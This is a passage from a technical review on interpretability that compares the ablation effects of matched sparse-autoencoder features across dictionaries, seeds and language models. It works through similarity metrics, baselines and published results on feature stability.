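Real later layers are not linear, and the matrix that best approximates them changes from token to token. The limit then applies to a weighted activation similarity, which gives more weight to tokens where the output is more sensitive to the features. Suppose feature 1 is active on tokens A and B and feature 2 on tokens A and C, always with a strength of 1. Their activation similarity is 0.5. But if the output is ten times as sensitive to both features at token A, the weighted similarity is 100/101, so the causal similarity could be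 as high as 0.99. This limit is still approximate because it treats each ablation as a small step. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the remaining error, which depends on how much the layers' response curves as the contribution is removed.

### Counting differences in size

Cosines ignore size. If the effects of one feature are always exactly half as large as those of the other, their causal similarity is still 1. Li's output error takes size into account:

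output error = Σ|*δ*₂ − *δ*₁|² / Σ|*δ*₁|²

where the sums run over all inputs. A matched pair passes his test if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half as large as the effect of feature 1. Li chose this cutoff himself and also tried 0.1 and 0.5.

Some algebra, worked out here from the two published definitions, connects the output error to causal similarity. Let *s* be the causal similarity over the same inputs, and let *r* be the total size of feature 2's effects divided by that of feature 1's:

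*r* = √(Σ|*δ*₂|² / Σ|*δ*₁|²)

Expanding the squared difference gives:

|*δ*₂ − *δ*₁|² = |*δ*₁|² + |*δ*₂|² − 2(*δ*₁ · *δ*₂)

Now sum over the inputs and divide by Σ|*δ*₁|². The first term becomes 1 and the second becomes *r*². By the definition of causal similarity, the sum of *δ*₁ · *δ*₂ is *s* times the total sizes of both sets of effects, so the last term becomes 2*rs*:

output error = 1 + *r*² − 2*rs*

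Li gives a formula of the same form for comparing two features at the ablated layer, where their effects are just their contributions. There, *s* is the decoder similarity times the activation similarity. This agrees with the factorization above, since nothing has yet transformed the directions.

Unlike causal similarity, the output error depends on which feature comes first. If *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, the error is 1 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.25, and the pair just passes. If we swap the features, *r* = 2 and the error is 1 + 4 − 4 = 1, the same as for a counterpart with no effect.

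For a given positive *s*, the error is smallest when *r* = *s*, where it equals 1 − *s*². An error of at most 0.25 therefore requires *s*² to be at least 0.75, so *s* must be at least about 0.87. Close to that minimum, a pair passes only if the sizes are just right:

| Causal similarity | Size ratios that pass | Size ratios that pass in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 to 1.50 | 0.67 to 1.50 |
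| 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.34 | 0.75 to 1.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 to 1.14 | 0.87 to 1.14 |
| 0.87 | 0.79 to 0.95 | none |

A pair can pass in both orders only if its causal similarity is at least 0.875. I would use the output error to decide whether one ablation can replace another. I would also report causal similarity, because it helps distinguish failures due to size alone from failures due to unrelated effects, which are much more serious.

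### Input by input, or on average

Both scores compare effects on the same input. The alternative is to average each feature's effects first and then compare the two averages, which can give the opposite answer. Take the recipe feature and the weather feature again, which share a direction but are never active together. Suppose that removing either one lowers the logit of "degrees" by 2 wherever the feature is active:

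| Change in the logit of "degrees" | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe feature | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Weather feature | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

One of the two effects is zero on every input, so the causal similarity is 0 and the output error is 2. The average effects are identical, though in a real model they would probably differ a little because the later layers respond differently to recipes and forecasts.

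The contradiction arises because comparing averages also compares effects on different inputs. The dot product of the two averages includes the recipe feature's effect on Recipe 1 times the weather feature's effect on Forecast 2, a term that causal similarity leaves out.

The input-by-input score measures whether removing one feature would have the same effect on a given text as removing the other. Someone who has fixed a problem by ablating a feature needs this score to repeat the fix with another dictionary. The averaged score measures whether the two features push the output in the same direction when they are active, even if they are active in different places. It is more useful for finding features in a dictionary that each do part of the same job.

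Hoang and colleagues found few features with consistent effects, so a comparison of two features' average effects should also report the average pairwise cosine similarity of each feature's own effects across inputs. Otherwise, a low similarity between the two averages could mean either that the features do different things or that neither average describes its feature well.

Even when effects are compared input by input, a few large ones can determine the result. Suppose two features both lower a logit by 10 on one prompt, but on another prompt one lowers it by 1 and the other raises it by 1. Their causal similarity is (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98. If we instead compute a cosine for each prompt and average the two, we get 0. The separate cosines show the disagreement, but averaging them gives equal weight to prompts on which neither feature has much effect.

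### Choosing which features to compare

Two dictionaries of 32,768 features each form about a billion possible pairs. Researchers therefore usually pair features by direction or activation, which take little compute to compare, and measure effects only for the matched pairs.

The simplest rule is to pair each feature with its nearest neighbor, but then several features can end up with the same partner. Suppose features A and B in one dictionary have these similarities to features X and Y in the other:

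| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

X is the nearest neighbor of both A and B. Pairing A with X because they have the highest similarity leaves B with Y, for a total similarity of 1.00. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives 1.65. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total without trying every possibility. Paulo and Belrose use it, and so does Li. The choice of rule may not matter much in practice. Paulo and Belrose found that the algorithm paired most features with their nearest neighbor, and that using nearest neighbors instead left the share of matched features essentially unchanged.

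A one-to-one pairing gives every feature a partner, even if no good one exists. Paulo and Belrose therefore also required a minimum cosine and the same partner in the encoder and decoder pairings. When the two pairings disagreed, both cosines were usually low. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that the two pairings will almost certainly agree if each training run's features converge to the same well-separated set. Frequent disagreement therefore suggests that the runs have not converged in this way.

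Pairing features by direction can also miss the feature in the other dictionary with the most similar effect. If two features have the same effect but perpendicular directions, the algorithm has no basis for pairing them, and nobody will compare their fingerprints. So when a matched pair's fingerprints differ, the other dictionary may still contain a feature with the same effect.

### Features that split

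A one-to-one pairing also breaks down when one dictionary uses two features for something that another dictionary represents with one. Suppose a feature in one dictionary is active on all numbers before "degrees", and the other dictionary has separate recipe and weather features with the same direction and the same strengths. If each of these accounts for half of the original feature's total squared strength, *m*, its activation similarity to the original is:

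(*m*/2) / √(*m* × *m*/2) = √½ ≈ 0.71

Every decoder similarity here is 1, so the pairing algorithm can match the original feature with either half and must match the other half with an unrelated feature.

If the later layers act linearly, the causal similarity between the original and each half is also 0.71. The size ratio is 0.71 as well, so the output error is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and neither half passes Li's test. Yet removing both halves has the same effect as removing the original. Li allows for this by also building replacements from several features. One method adds as many as eight features, one at a time, choosing whichever brings the combined contribution closest to the original's. Another fits a weighted sum of all the features in the other dictionary. These replacements raised the number of passes only slightly.

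Optimal transport can match one feature to several. It finds the plan for moving goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest total cost. In the version that Suvorikova and colleagues use, each feature holds an amount equal to its share of its dictionary's total squared activation strength, and moving one unit between two features costs 2 × (1 − similarity). The plan must empty every feature in one dictionary and fill every feature in the other, but it can divide a feature's amount among several counterparts. If a feature splits evenly in two, half of its amount goes to each piece. If it splits into pieces of 50%, 30% and 20%, the transported shares are those same percentages, which are easier to interpret than the activation similarities of 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45.

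In a full dictionary, all the features draw on the same counterparts, so the shares may be less tidy. Suvorikova and colleagues also add a penalty that spreads each feature's amount more widely, which makes the plan unique and easier to compute. Because of this penalty, even comparing a dictionary with itself gives a nonzero cost. Before correcting for this cost, they found that dictionaries for a small story model differed more on stories about families than on stories about animals. With the strongest penalty they tried, the correction removed about 75% of the gap between the two topics.

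The total cost is a sum over features, so it also shows which features account for the difference between two dictionaries. Suvorikova and colleagues calculated this breakdown for GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and a 33-million-parameter story model, using activation similarity and two dictionary sizes for each. The weakest features, which together held about 10% of the squared activation strength, accounted for 28% to 40% of the cost. Comparing only the strongest features would therefore miss much of the difference.

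### Features that absorb others

In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of what a general feature represents. Suppose one dictionary has a feature for words that begin with "a" and another for the word "about", and both are active on "about". In a second dictionary, the "a" feature is active on other words that begin with "a" but not on "about", so the "about" feature adds both the "a" direction and the "about" direction. The "a" feature of Peng and colleagues that misses most "ab" words may have formed this way.

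If "about" accounts for 20% of the original general feature's squared strength, the original feature has an activation similarity of √0.8 ≈ 0.89 to the reduced general feature and √0.2 ≈ 0.45 to the enlarged "about" feature. In the simple model that Suvorikova and colleagues analyze, optimal transport sends 80% of the original feature to the reduced general feature and 20% to the "about" feature, so the transport plan measures how much the "about" feature has absorbed.

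This interpretation can fail if the costs are based on causal similarity instead. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case in which the general and specific directions push the output in opposite ways, and the general one is twice as strong on the shared tokens. The enlarged feature is active on exactly the same tokens as the original specific feature but has the opposite effect, so their causal similarity is −1. With 20% absorption, the minimum-cost plan sends the whole specific feature to the reduced general feature, although those two are never active on the same tokens.

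Downstream effects may still help find absorption within one dictionary. The enlarged "about" feature and the reduced general feature are never active together, but removing either one affects what the model does with words that begin with "a". One proposal is to search for pairs of features that have effects in common but are never active on the same token, recording the effects as changes in the features of a second dictionary, usually in a later layer.

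This search must compare averages, because the input-by-input similarity of such a pair is always zero. Suppose removing the "about" feature lowers two later features equally, the first for "about" and the second for words that begin with "a". Suppose also that removing the general feature lowers only the second. The average effects are then proportional to (1, 1) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. In an ordinary split, neither piece would have the extra effect on the later "about" feature.

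Pairs without absorption can look the same, however. Features for "Los" and "Angeles" are also never active on the same token, and removing either one could affect the same predictions about California. The method also fails if the second dictionary has the same absorption, because that dictionary then has no separate feature for the shared effect. In early tests, the scores did not separate absorbed pairs from other pairs, so the proposal is not yet a usable detector.

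### What would unrelated features score?

A similarity of 0.7 is generally stronger evidence of a match when the fingerprints are longer. The cosine between two random directions in *n* dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, which is 0.5 in 4 dimensions and about 0.03 in 1,000. If the fingerprint is four task scores, about 9% of random pairs would have a cosine above 0.7, and the best of 1,000 random candidates would typically reach about 0.99. With 1,000 independent numbers, the best of 1,000 candidates would typically reach only about 0.1. Short fingerprints may therefore be enough to check one proposed pair, but they are poorly suited to searching a dictionary for a match.

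A long fingerprint can behave like a short one if its entries rise and fall together. Hoang and colleagues measure the effective number of dimensions in one feature's effects with the formula 1/Σ*p*², where each *p* is the share of the total squared size along one independent direction. The same formula works for a collection of fingerprints. If four directions account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the effective number of dimensions is 1/0.30, or about 3.3, even if each fingerprint contains 147,000 numbers. Fingerprints would then match by chance about as often as vectors with three or four entries.

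Shuffled pairs give a baseline that doesn't depend on estimating this number. The researcher keeps both dictionaries, gives each feature another feature's partner, and computes the same scores. If many ablations make the same common words more likely, for example, the shuffled pairs will also have positive similarities, and matched pairs have to score higher than those, not just above zero. No shuffled pair passed Li's test. Ideally, the shuffle should exchange partners between features that are active about equally often. Two rare features will almost never be active on the same input, so their causal similarity will be close to zero whatever their effects, which makes the baseline easy to beat.

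We also need to know how much a score depends on the particular inputs. For averaged fingerprints, the researcher can divide the inputs in half, average the effects in each half, and compare the feature with itself. If every effect has a length of one, the average pairwise cosine is *c*, and each half has *n* inputs, the cosine between the two averages should be about:

*nc* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

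With 32 inputs in each half, a feature's average matches itself at 0.99 for *c* = 0.8, 0.78 for *c* = 0.1 and 0.24 for *c* = 0.01. When that match is only 0.24, a low score against a feature in another dictionary is weak evidence that the two differ.

Input-by-input fingerprints need a different check because the two halves contain different inputs, so their entries don't correspond. The researcher instead scores the same pair of features on each half and compares the two scores, as Li does with his pass-or-fail results.

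Unreliable scores also weaken the observed correlations between different measures. Suvorikova and colleagues restate an old statistical result that the observed correlation equals the true one times √(*R*₁*R*₂), where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the measures' reliabilities, meaning each measure's correlation with an independent repeat of itself. Suppose that across pairs of features, decoder similarity and causal similarity have a true correlation of 0.9. Decoder similarity has no sampling error, so its reliability is 1. If causal similarity has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be only 0.64. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent, which may not hold when both are computed from the same inputs, as activation similarity and causal similarity usually are.

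## Do matched features in separately trained dictionaries have the same effect when removed?

Li ran the most direct test, but on two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, rather than a language model. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs had closely similar effects when removed. Studies of language models have covered parts of the question, such as whether matched features are active on the same tokens and how much recurring features matter to the model's predictions.

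### A direct test in vision encoders

These encoders output a vector for each image patch rather than predicting words, so Li measured an ablation's effect as the change in all of the last layer's output vectors.

He tested three settings, each with five SAEs trained from different seeds on the same 4,000 images. He sampled 128 features from each SAE and used the one-to-one pairing of decoder directions to find each feature's match in each of the other four. This gave 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per setting. He then measured the effects of removing these features on 500 images that no SAE had trained on. A pair passed if its output error was at most 0.25.

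| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average features active per vector | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Strong matches | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Strong matches that pass | 59% | 79% | 89% |
| Weak matches that pass | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Features that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

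A match is strong if the cosine is above 0.7 for both the decoder directions and the encoder vectors, and weak otherwise. On 500 new images, the number of passing pairs changed by at most 12 in any setting.

Several controls show that pairs don't pass by accident. Li trained SAEs whose decoder directions were frozen at their random starting values, so that only the encoder could learn, and matched the sampled features into them. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed. In two of the settings, he also trained SAEs on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, and only one of 5,120 pairs passed. He then kept the real SAEs but gave each feature another feature's match. None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed, while 54, 230 and 356 of the 512 correct pairs for the same features did.

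In a further check, Li copied each SAE, left its decoder directions unchanged, and moved the encoder vectors to different features. Every feature then had a match with a decoder cosine of exactly 1 that was active in the wrong places. None of these pairs passed, so a shared decoder direction is not enough to pass the test.

The settings differ in several ways, but a fourth, which Li used to develop the test, makes them easier to compare. It used layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, and 41% of its pairs passed. Switching to SigLIP left the pass rate at 41%, halving the number of features raised it to 70%, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. The layer and dictionary size therefore seem to matter more than the choice between these two encoders. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries also share more directions across seeds in language models.

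All of these rates could change with more training data. The 4,000 images supply only about a million vectors for DINOv2, and training goes over them about 80 times.

### Why do so many matches fail?

Most failures occur because the other SAE has no close match. At layer 6 of DINOv2, four in five matches are weak, because the pairing algorithm has to assign a partner even when no close match exists. The SAEs at this layer also have the most features active at once, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that such SAEs overlap less.

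At layer 6, 208 of the 512 strong matches fail. Some of these failures follow from the cutoffs. To pass at the ablated layer, a pair needs decoder and activation similarities whose product is at least 0.87. Two features with a decoder similarity of 0.75 can count as a strong match, but they will miss this cutoff even if they are active on exactly the same tokens. Later layers could bring the features' effects closer together, but they seldom changed whether a pair passed. In each setting, predictions based on comparing contributions at the ablated layer were wrong in at most 34 of the 2,560 cases.

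The strict cutoff can't explain every failure, however. Li also tried a looser bound of 0.5, which a pair can meet with a causal similarity as low as 0.71. At layer 6, this raised the pass rate from 12% to 16%, or about 417 pairs, so at least 95 of the 512 strong matches still fail.

Feature splitting seems to explain few of the failures. Li's replacements built from up to eight features added at most five passing pairs per setting. His weighted sums of all the features in the other SAE added 41 to 62, but they made at most 11 of the weak matches pass in any setting. Li fitted the replacements to the contributions, though, so he could have missed a group of features that adds something different to the activation but has the same effect on the output.

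Whether a pair passes depends mostly on the original feature, rather than on which SAE supplies the match. At layer 6, 50 of the 640 sampled features passed in all four other SAEs, and they account for 200 of the 304 passing pairs. If each pair had an independent 12% chance of passing, we would expect fewer than one such feature. In the other two settings, features that pass in every other SAE account for at least 80% of the passes. An SAE therefore seems to contain some features whose effects we can reproduce with almost any other seed, and many whose effects we can't reproduce reliably.

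Li also checked whether passing pairs represent the same kind of object. He named a feature after an object category if the outlines of those objects covered at least half of its activity, but more than 90% of features got no name. When both features in a pair had names, the names matched in all 201 passing pairs and in 29 of the 30 failing pairs. Thirty pairs are too few to estimate how often failing pairs match, but they show that two features can respond to the same kind of object and still have different effects.

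### Are matched features active on the same tokens in a language model?

No one appears to have published the same test on a language model. Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity, but their confidence intervals for comparing dictionaries cover only directions and activations. The closest attempt may be an anonymous benchmark of methods for matching features across seeds, under review at the journal TMLR. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), it evaluates the matches through ablation effects and by substituting one feature for another.

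However, there is good evidence on where matched features are active. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M, a small language model, from three seeds. They called a feature stable if each of the other two dictionaries had a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. After a billion tokens of training, 64% of features were stable in SAEs with 64 features active per token, and 56% were stable with 128 active. With 256 active, only 3% were stable, partly because most features in those SAEs were hardly ever active.

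They then compared the activation strengths of each stable feature and its closest match. The median correlation was 0.90 with both 64 and 128 features active. For the second-closest match, it was at most 0.03. These features are active on so few tokens that the correlation is almost the same as activation similarity. Cases like the recipe and weather features, which share a direction but are never active together, must therefore be uncommon among stable features in these SAEs.

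A pair with an activation similarity of 0.90 needs a decoder similarity of at least 0.96 to reach the required product of 0.87 at the ablated layer. A typical stable feature would therefore pass Li's test only if the two decoder directions were nearly identical, unless the later layers made the effects more alike. The 0.7 cutoff doesn't guarantee directions that similar, so we can't assume that 64% of the features in these SAEs would pass.

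*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also suggests that agreement in direction comes first. It used several measures to compare SAEs trained from different seeds, and found that longer training made their decoder directions agree more, while agreement in activation and function lagged behind. After short training, the directions could be almost as different as those in random dictionaries, even though reconstruction had stopped improving noticeably.

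### Do recurring features matter more to the model?

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a match, defined as a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable.

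To measure the features' importance, the researchers replaced GPT-2's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, left out a random group of features, and recorded the change in the model's next-token loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct token a lower probability. Leaving out stable features increased the loss much more, even though each comparison removed four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, but the unstable group was four times as large and so had more activity in total, which means rarity doesn't explain the difference. Stable features are more likely to activate very strongly, which may explain part of it.

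This result fits Li's. In each of the five SAEs at layer 6 of DINOv2, the features that passed in all other SAEs reconstructed more of the activation's variance than any of 200 random groups of the same size. Among the DINOv2 SAEs with half as many features, this was true of only one.

But Gerasimov and colleagues never compared the effects of matched features. They removed whole groups of features and recorded the loss, a single number that doesn't show which predictions changed. In principle, the important features in two dictionaries could have similar directions while individual matches had quite different effects. The high correlations Lim and colleagues found make this unlikely to be the usual case, at least in a small Pythia model.

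Unstable features contain more than noise. Many seem to respond to fragments of words, since descriptions written by a language model mention substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in much the same subspace (set of dimensions) of the activation, so the SAEs may be describing the same part of it with different features.

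They tested this explanation with artificial data in which 80 features could point anywhere in 32 dimensions and another 20 all lay in the same two dimensions. SAEs trained from different seeds almost always found the first 80, but the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

A small example shows why a shared subspace isn't enough to reproduce an ablation. Suppose that the activation has two dimensions and that dictionary A has one feature for each, while dictionary B has features along the two diagonals. The contributions to two activations are:

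| Activation | A's features | B's features |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 2) and (1, −1) |
| (3, 2) | (3, 0) and (0, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) and (0.5, −0.5) |

Ablating A's first feature subtracts (3, 0) from both activations. To subtract the same vector using B's features, we need 0.75 times one feature's contribution plus 1.5 times the other's for the first activation, but the weights are 0.6 and 3 for the second, so no fixed weights work for both. Removing both features in either dictionary subtracts the whole activation.

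This could explain why Li's weighted replacements rescued so few weak matches. It also suggests comparing the effects of removing groups of features, because two groups could have the same fingerprint even if no feature in one has a counterpart in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that a shared subspace may not explain every unstable feature. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable.

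### Recurring features with no detectable effect on a task

The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability across seeds as a "practical faithfulness filter", a way to select features that reflect what the model really does. Fujisawa and Kondo (2026), in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, found a case where this filter would mislead.

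Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B, a language model, with a version fine-tuned on math by reinforcement learning. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models and gives each feature a separate decoder direction in each model. If a feature's direction is much longer in one model than in the other, researchers may take this as a sign of what fine-tuning changed. The features that Fujisawa and Kondo selected this way recurred across seeds. But in 100 paired comparisons, ablating them had no detectable effect specific to the math task, compared with random ablations of the same size.

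Two other experiments suggest that model-specific features can recur across seeds even when fine-tuning didn't cause them. Both experiments used the original model on both sides of the crosscoder. When the two sides received identical activations, none of 12 crosscoders produced any model-specific features. When each side received a separate half of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many of these features as in the comparison between the original and fine-tuned models, and the features recurred across seeds about as reliably. Since both sides were the same model, the crosscoders had evidently learned a consistent difference between the two sets of activations that fine-tuning can't have caused.

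This is consistent with the result on GPT-2, because stable features can matter more on average even if some of them have no effect on a given task. The Qwen features may also have affected other outputs, and 100 comparisons could be too few to detect a small effect on math. A null result on one task also doesn't show that two matched features differ, since it could be that neither affects that task.

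### Features for the same token in different kinds of SAE

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared features from SAEs trained with different methods, not just different seeds. It studied single-token features, which respond to one vocabulary token and close variants of it. Researchers can pair these features across SAEs by their shared token instead of by direction.

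For the ablations, Cho and colleagues chose features whose decoder direction was much closer to the model's input vector for one token than to the vector for any other. They ablated each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 short passages and recorded the average change in that token's logit. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, this lowered the logit significantly more than ablating random features of similar strength did, so these single-token features usually raise their token's logit.

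The size of the effect depends on the SAE. The table shows the average logit change in two Gemma models for features from Gemma Scope and BatchTopK SAEs. BatchTopK SAEs limit the average number of active features per token across a batch, rather than fixing the number for each token.

| | Gemma Scope | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, first quarter of layers | −0.020 | −0.006 |
| Gemma 2 2B, last quarter of layers | −0.262 | −0.182 |
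| Gemma 3 1B, first quarter of layers | −0.010 | −0.070 |
| Gemma 3 1B, last quarter of layers | −0.043 | −0.229 |

Removing Gemma Scope features has larger effects in one model, and removing BatchTopK features has larger effects in the other, so neither family's features are always more important. These averages may also cover different tokens in each SAE. A fairer comparison used 627 pairs from both models in which both features stood for the same token. Removing the BatchTopK feature had a larger effect on the predictions read off from later layers (effect size 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1) and a slightly larger effect on the token's rank (0.12).

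The rule that decides which features are active can't by itself explain the difference between the families. Cho and colleagues tested the rule by training two SAEs of the same size on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B. One used TopK, and the other used JumpReLU, the rule in Gemma Scope, which gives each feature its own activation threshold. Among 142 tokens, the JumpReLU features had the larger effects, with an effect size of 0.20, whereas in the earlier comparison the JumpReLU features had the smaller effects. The training data, the dictionary size and other details of training remain possible causes.

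After an ablation, the token's rank at the same layer stayed within about twice its original value for 96% to 98% of features in Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama models, compared with 62% to 71% of Gemma Scope features in the two Gemma 2 models. This difference could just as well come from the language models, because the full-depth experiments use Llama Scope only on two Llama-type models and Gemma Scope only on Gemma models, although the abstract describes it as a difference "on the same base model". The Gemma Scope figure also varies a lot within the Gemma family, as it was 91% on Gemma 3 1B.

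The paired comparisons within Gemma are better evidence, but they measure only the size of an effect on selected outputs, so the two features could still change the rest of the vocabulary in different ways. They also have a version of the problem Noël identified, because each feature's average covers the tokens where its own encoder activates it, and the two sets of tokens may come from different passages.

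### When the true features are known

In a real language model, no one can check a learned feature against the true one. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* allows this check by using a toy model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions. The toy model represents 22 of them well and drops the rest. The experiment trains SAEs with 128 features and counts a true feature as recovered if some decoder direction has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

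In a deliberately weak SAE, all 22 features counted as recovered. But for 17 of them, the matched SAE feature was never active when the true feature was present, so ablating it on those inputs did nothing. In a well-trained SAE, this happened for only 2 of the 22. Some of the failed matches had a cosine similarity above 0.999, so raising the cutoff would not have caught them.

One cause is that the toy model can store two features as opposite directions along the same line. If we ignore the sign, a single SAE feature matches both almost perfectly, but it is active for only one of them because activation strengths can't be negative. Adding the SAE feature's direction with the sign reversed can still produce the other true feature's effect. This intervention would therefore seem to confirm the match, while ablation would show no effect.

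This cause would not affect Li's matches, because his cosines are signed, but the other cause could. In a weak TopK SAE, a feature with the right direction may never become active because it is never among the strongest features, which are the only ones the SAE selects.

The same audit of a published SAE for GPT-2 small began with 83 concepts. Only seven had a close match by direction, and one of those matches was never active when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common this problem is in language models. The audit also compares features with concepts rather than with features from another dictionary, so it is better evidence of the risk of matching by direction than of differences between seeds.

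### How far do the results agree?

The studies agree that a similar direction is weak evidence of a similar effect, especially when the SAE is poorly trained or has many features active at once. They also suggest that features with close matches in both the encoder and the decoder are much more likely to have similar effects. In Li's three main settings, most strong matches passed the ablation test and no weak ones did.

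Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies define a match differently. The toy experiment matches features without considering the sign of the direction or the encoder, which explains how a near-perfect match can have no effect. Cho and colleagues require only that two features respond to the same token, so their pairs may include features with quite different directions. Their results show that features with the same label can have effects of different sizes, but not how Li's strong matches would behave in a language model.

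We can make a rough guess for language models. In Paulo and Belrose's Llama 3 8B dictionary, 30% of the features met nearly the same standard that Li used for strong matches. If those features passed Li's test at the rates he found for strong matches, 59% to 89%, then about 18% to 27% of the dictionary would have a counterpart in the other SAE with nearly the same effect. The true figure could easily fall outside this range, because Li measured those rates on small dictionaries for vision encoders, using a different type of SAE.

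Running Li's test on language models would replace this guess with a measurement. The 96 GPT-2 dictionaries would be a good place to start because Gerasimov and colleagues have already estimated how often each feature's direction recurs. If stable features usually passed, researchers would have much better grounds for expecting an ablation to work the same way with another seed. If many failed, the next step would be to check whether the matched features were active on different tokens or whether small differences in direction had grown in the later layers.

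## Can features of different language models be compared this way?

Researchers can in principle compare ablation effects across language models, because every model outputs probabilities for the next token. They can't compare decoder directions this way, since a direction only has meaning within one model's activations. Before comparing effects, they need to account for differences in how the models split text into tokens and how confident their predictions are.

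### Why directions can't be compared

The numbers in an activation vector have no fixed meaning across models. Suppose one model represents "French" as (3, 0), and its later layers read the first number. Another model could represent it as (0, 3), have later layers that read the second number, and give the same outputs. More generally, apart from some complications with normalization, rotating every activation in a model doesn't change its outputs if we adjust the weights that read and write the activations to match. Two models trained from different random weights can therefore represent the same feature along different axes, even if they have the same architecture and training data.

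*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine copies of Pythia 70M trained from different seeds. McCann, an independent researcher, trained an SAE on one copy and applied it to the activations of the others. From the third of the six layers onward, its reconstructions were worse on average than guessing the mean activation. For each of the other copies, McCann then used one batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned its activations with those of the first. With that rotation, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations looked random, since their average distance from no rotation was 31.99 and random rotations in 512 dimensions would give about 32.00.

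But good reconstruction doesn't show that the same features are active. In a toy model that McCann also studied, SAEs explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. On Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activation strengths in two copies was still only 0.25 to 0.44 after the rotation, depending on the layer, up from at most 0.08 before it.

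Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each copy, the best match for a feature in another copy had an average decoder cosine above 0.9 in the middle layers. If the axes were randomly rotated, the best of about 4,000 candidates should reach only about 0.2. This could have happened because the SAEs started from the same random weights and their decoder directions moved little during training, a problem Paulo and Belrose suspected in an earlier study. These experiments come from one researcher and cover only small models. They are good evidence that directions need aligning before comparison, but weaker evidence that a rotation is the only difference between two copies.

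When two models' activation vectors have different lengths, no rotation can turn one into the other. Researchers can fit a more general linear map, but *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) found that such maps explained only 61% of the variance on average between four models with one to two billion parameters. If we compared directions through a map this rough, we couldn't easily distinguish errors in the map from differences between the features. Fingerprints don't need a map, because each one records changes in its own model's output.

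### Aligning texts and outputs

Both models should process the same texts, but they may split them into different tokens. Ognev and colleagues give the example of "1989", which may be one token in one model and "198" followed by "9" in another. Their procedure goes through a text in all four models at once. Where the tokens differ, it extends whichever piece is shortest until every model's piece contains the same text, then records the activation at the last token of each piece.

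English text is usually easy to align. In 93% of the pieces, every model used a single token, and the procedure aligned 11,496 of 11,505 passages completely. The other nine passages contained long strings of digits or scripts such as Khmer and Lao, which some of the tokenizers break into fragments of characters.

Recording only the last token works for comparing activations, but an ablation should cover every token in the piece. In one model, a feature for years might be active on an earlier token such as "198", and ablating only the last token would make the feature's effect look too small.

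The outputs need aligning too, which we can do by comparing the probabilities of whole strings rather than single tokens. One model's probability for the token "198" covers 1984 as well as 1989, so we can't compare it with another model's probability for the single token "1989". If the first model gives "198" a probability of 40% and then gives "9" a probability of 50%, its probability for "1989" split that way is 20%. Doing this for every possible string is impractical, but it works for a short list of candidate answers.

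A simpler option is to keep only the tokens that appear in both vocabularies, but this discards the effects on all other tokens. Task scores, such as accuracy or translation quality, work for any two models but contain much less detail.

### Why effect sizes need rescaling

Even with the same texts and the same output measure, an ablation can look much more important in one model because that model was less confident to begin with. Suppose that removing a feature lowers the logit of the correct answer by 1 in both models and leaves the other logits alone:

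| | Probability before | Probability after | Drop (percentage points) | KL (nats) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident model | 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 0.12 | −1 |
| More confident model | 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 0.03 | −1 |

The drop in probability is three times as large in the less confident model, and the KL is almost four times as large. The log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), change by the same amount in both, so they are a better measure here.

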